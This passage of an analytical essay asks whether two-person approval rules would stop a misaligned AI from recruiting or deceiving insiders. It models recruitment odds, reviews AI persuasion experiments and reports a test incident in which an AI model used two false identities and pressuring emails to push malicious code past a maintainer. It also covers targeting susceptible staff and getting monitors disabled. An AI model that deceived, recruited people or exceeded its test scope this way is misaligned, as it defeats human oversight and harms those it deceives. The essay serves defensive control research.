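These percentages do not apply directly to model weights or missiles. Nurses are looking for honest mistakes, they check far more often than a launch crew turns keys, and no machine withholds the drug until the second nurse has done her own calculation. But the same gap could exist wherever a record shows that a second person approved but not whether that person checked independently. A defector who can tell his approver what to expect can deceive him instead of recruiting him, so an AI would need only one defector.

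### Illustration: how many people are willing

Suppose that each employee is willing to help an adversary with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that a group of n people contains at least one willing person is

1 − (1 − p)^n,

and the chance that it contains at least two is

1 − (1 − p)^n − np(1 − p)^(n−1).

The table takes p as 1 percent. That figure is an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic, since nobody has measured it.

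| People in the group | At least one willing | At least two willing | At least three willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.43% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% | 8% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% | 99.7% |

Requiring two people instead of one to carry out a dangerous act cuts the risk by a factor of more than 20 in a team of ten, but requiring two or even three barely reduces it among 1,000 employees. If any two of 1,000 people can carry out the act, limiting that authority to ten people reduces the risk far more than requiring a third signature.

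A large organization can get much of the same benefit by assigning the second person. If software picks the approver at random for each request, a defector has a 1 percent chance of getting a willing one, however many people work there. The draw has to be binding, because a defector who learns the approver's name before committing to the request can withdraw it and try again. With 69 draws, he would have an even chance of finding a willing approver.

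Even if a willing pair exists, an adversary may not be able to find it. Under this assumption, about ten of 1,000 employees would be willing, but nothing outwardly identifies them.

### Illustration: how many people report

An adversary who doesn't know who is willing has to ask. Suppose that each person approached accepts with probability a, reports the approach with probability r, and otherwise refuses and keeps quiet. One report ends the attempt. Quiet refusals cost the adversary only time, so what matters is whether the next person who does anything else accepts or reports. The chance of an acceptance is a/(a + r), and the chance of getting k acceptances before the first report is

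(a/(a + r))^k.

With another pair of invented inputs, a at 5 percent and r at 20 percent, the adversary recruits one person 20 percent of the time, two people 4 percent and three people 0.8 percent. The next table keeps a at 5 percent and varies r.

| Chance that a person reports | One recruit | Two recruits | Three recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 4% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 33% | 11% | 4% |
| 5% | 50% | 25% | 13% |
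| 1% | 83% | 69% | 58% |

A two-person rule is therefore much more effective where people report attempts to recruit them. Requiring a second recruit cuts the adversary's chance of success by four-fifths when the reporting rate is 20 percent, but by only one-sixth when it is 1 percent.

A report also has to lead to action. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems. Of these insiders, 97 percent had already worried a supervisor or coworker, but the organization had ignored the signs. If an employer follows up on only half the reports it receives, a reporting rate of 20 percent protects it no better than a rate of 10 percent would if it followed up on all of them.

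With these numbers, a successful search for two recruits takes eight approaches on average, so an adversary who needs two people from an assigned team of ten may run out of candidates. But the formula covers only a single attempt. A human recruiter may go to prison after the first report, whereas an AI that works through invented identities could abandon one and start again with another. If it could make 25 separate attempts, each with a 4 percent chance of success, it would have a 64 percent chance of recruiting a pair. The security team therefore has to trace a reported message back to the AI, because blocking the account that sent it ends only one attempt.

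### Friends, grievances and prior knowledge

Both calculations assume that people decide independently. Suppose instead that in 19 years out of 20 nobody on a team of ten would help an adversary, but in the other year a bitter dispute gives each member a 20 percent chance of being willing. Average willingness is still 1 percent. Because willing people now tend to appear in the same year, the chance that the team contains at least one in a given year falls from 9.6 to 4.5 percent, but the chance that it contains at least two rises about sevenfold, from 0.43 to 3.1 percent. A two-person rule therefore protects the company least during a dispute, when its employees are most likely to help an adversary.

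Disputes of this kind are a plausible cause of sabotage. In the same study of computer saboteurs that Bunn and Sagan cite, 92 percent of the cases followed an unwelcome event at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a quarrel with the employer. In a round of layoffs, many people experience such an event on the same day.

Friendship weakens the second calculation. Suppose the first recruit suggests a friend who has a 50 percent chance of accepting and a 5 percent chance of reporting the approach. The chance of recruiting both is then 18 percent, only slightly lower than the 20 percent for the first alone. Family ties can have the same effect. In *Insider Threats*, a CISAC panel discussion at Stanford University, Scott Sagan said that the two bodyguards who killed Indira Gandhi were cousins who had conspired to serve on the same detail. Friendship can also help the defender, since someone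 who refuses an approach and keeps quiet about it at work may still tell a friend who reports it.

An adversary who knows whom to ask has a further advantage. An AI that can read a company's internal messages might learn who has just lost a promotion or fallen into debt. If it approaches only people who would accept with probability 20 percent and report it with probability 5 percent, it has an 80 percent chance of recruiting one person before anyone reports it, a 64 percent chance of recruiting two and a 51 percent chance of recruiting three. Limiting what an AI system can read about the staff would thus provide some of the same protection as requiring an extra approver.

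### What the persuasion experiments measured

The best recent evidence on how well AI can persuade people comes from experiments on political opinions and charity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader across 18,978 written conversations. The AI systems moved people's political attitudes 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

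In another of their experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. So the AI could get people to act as well as change their survey answers, though the act cost them at most £1.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human typing speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Participants also largely could not tell its accurate claims from its inaccurate ones. Both results suggest that two approvers should discuss a request with each other, away from the AI, and get the facts from another source.

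The shift in attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants whom the researchers contacted again after 5 to 10 months. After about four and a half months, the researchers could detect no effect on a new decision about giving. An AI that needed two people at once would have to use the first person before the effect wore off, or keep persuading him.

Hidden persuasion worked much less well in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a field experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. For eight weeks, one chatbot quietly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

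An AI that wanted to recruit an insider would have to choose between asking openly and influencing the employee gradually. An open request is more likely to succeed, but it gives the employee something to report. Gradual influence is harder to notice but seems to achieve little. In the recruitment formula, openness may raise both a and r, and the experiments do not show which rises faster.

None of these experiments tested whether an AI could persuade an insider to break a security rule. The participants risked nothing by changing their minds about a policy, while an employee who helps to steal model weights risks his job and possibly prison, and has probably had security training. Other differences could make an insider easier to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues used persuaders who were strangers to the participants, but an engineer may have worked with the same AI model every day for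 a year and come to rely on it. An AI would also look for the most susceptible person in a company, and average effects are a poor guide to how easily he could be persuaded.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's persuasiveness in experiments has not carried over to the real world. He reasons that if AI were so persuasive, its effects should be visible by now, because every political campaign and intelligence agency can use it. This is a reason to doubt that an AI could easily win over a reluctant employee, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could fool one, because a false message about a routine request doesn't have to change anyone's convictions.

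### An AI with two false identities

An AI has already tried to get a harmful change past a real human gatekeeper. In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. With the model's cyber safeguards switched off, the institute gave it internet access and asked it to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations.

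One of the model's targets was the maintainer of an open-source software project, according to *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026). The model submitted malicious code under a false identity, with a harmless-sounding explanation. It used a second false identity to endorse the code, emailed the maintainer to press for approval, and falsely reassured a user who asked questions. The people involved were vigilant, and the attempt failed.

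The model planned to deceive someone into helping, so it needed no defectors. It also invented the second person. If the project had accepted any change supported by two accounts, the model could have met the requirement by itself, just as one employee with two accounts can defeat a purchasing system. The attempt closely resembles the one on XZ Utils, but the model made it during a test, while Jia Tan's took more than two years. One failure is little evidence of how often such attempts would succeed, especially against maintainers as tired as Lasse Collin was.

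### Would two-person rules hinder an AI?

Levy and colleagues at the AI safety group FAR.AI favor rules that nobody can bypass, requiring several people to authorize transfers of model weights, changes to the sandboxes that confine AI systems, and redirection of safety research. An AI that had won over one engineer would still need authorization from a second, who could raise the alarm.

Experts disagree about how often an AI would succeed in persuading even one person. Levy and colleagues surveyed eight experts about five scenarios in which an AI persuades someone at an AI company to make a decision that weakens human control, such as merging flawed code or helping to copy out the weights. On average, the experts thought that access to a scheming AI would raise the chance of a bad decision by 20 to 30 percentage points. For the flawed code, one expert put the increase below 5 points because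 other AI systems would detect the flaw, while several put it above 30. They also disagreed about whether an employee's emotional bond with an AI would make much difference. Eight experts are too few to settle the question, and their estimates leave open whether the need to persuade someone would be a serious obstacle for an AI or a minor one.

Skeptics of two-person rules can argue that an AI could use dupes and so would not need defectors at all. In AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a fictional scenario, the chief executive wants an AI that is secretly loyal to him. His copy of the AI needs access to databases and computers, and someone has to disable certain monitors. He has a few submissive employees help under the pretext of a confidential investigation into insider threats. He is the only defector, because the employees believe the pretext.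 The scenario combines a false description of the request with a superior whom people are used to obeying, two weaknesses that have defeated real rules.

The AI may also already have all the access it needs. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that organizations should treat the AI models they deploy in sensitive work as potential insider threats, because the models could misuse their access. If an AI agent is allowed to copy files, change code or approve requests, no human needs to defect, and a rule for human employees does not apply to the agent.

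Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that automation would remove people from more and more of these tasks. If millions of copies of an AI worked in parallel, a rule requiring two human approvals might cover only a small part of the work. The company could extend the rule by requiring two people to approve any new permission for an AI agent. They would make that decision far less often than the agent acts, so they could give it proper attention.

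The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the optimistic case is about an act that requires two informed people, and the skeptical arguments are about ways to carry out the act without them. A two-person rule probably hinders an AI when both approvers are human, each has a source of information that the AI cannot alter, and the AI has no permission to perform the act itself. Few of the arrangements in the table at the start would meet all three conditions.

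### The least guarded route

An AI that wanted to cause a catastrophe might not care how it did so. It could try to get a copy of its weights out through the company that made it or the data center that runs it, or it could try to obtain dangerous DNA from a synthesis supplier. The number of human defectors it would need is the number required by the route that requires the fewest. The figures below are illustrative.

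| Situation | AI company | Data center | DNA supplier | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each route needs two defectors | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One supplier does not screen its orders | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The AI company then requires a third person | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Every supplier screens, but an AI agent can copy the weights unaided | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the third row, the AI company has made its own rule stricter, but the threshold stays the same because the AI can still use the supplier that does not screen.

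Each count of defectors has to cover a complete route. Someone who obtains dangerous DNA still needs the skill and equipment to use it. If that takes another knowing participant, the route needs two defectors even when the supplier doesn't check the order, but it needs only one if the same scientist can place the order and do the laboratory work. Stolen weights are of little use without computers to run them on, although an AI might rent those without human help.

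The threshold leaves out how hard each recruit is to find, but the recruitment formula can supply that. Suppose that the AI tries all three routes, that the attempts are independent, and that it recruits one person 20 percent of the time, two 4 percent of the time and three 0.8 percent of the time. In the second row of the table, its chance of succeeding somewhere is

1 − (0.96 × 0.96 × 0.80) = 26 percent.

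The chance falls to 24 percent if the AI company adds a third approver, or to 12 percent if the last supplier starts screening its orders instead.

The most important improvement may therefore have to come from outside the organization most worried about AI. An AI company can decide how many of its employees must approve access to the weights, and it can negotiate with its cloud provider. But it has no authority over a DNA supplier in another country, and that supplier has little reason to spend money to close a gap in someone else's defenses.
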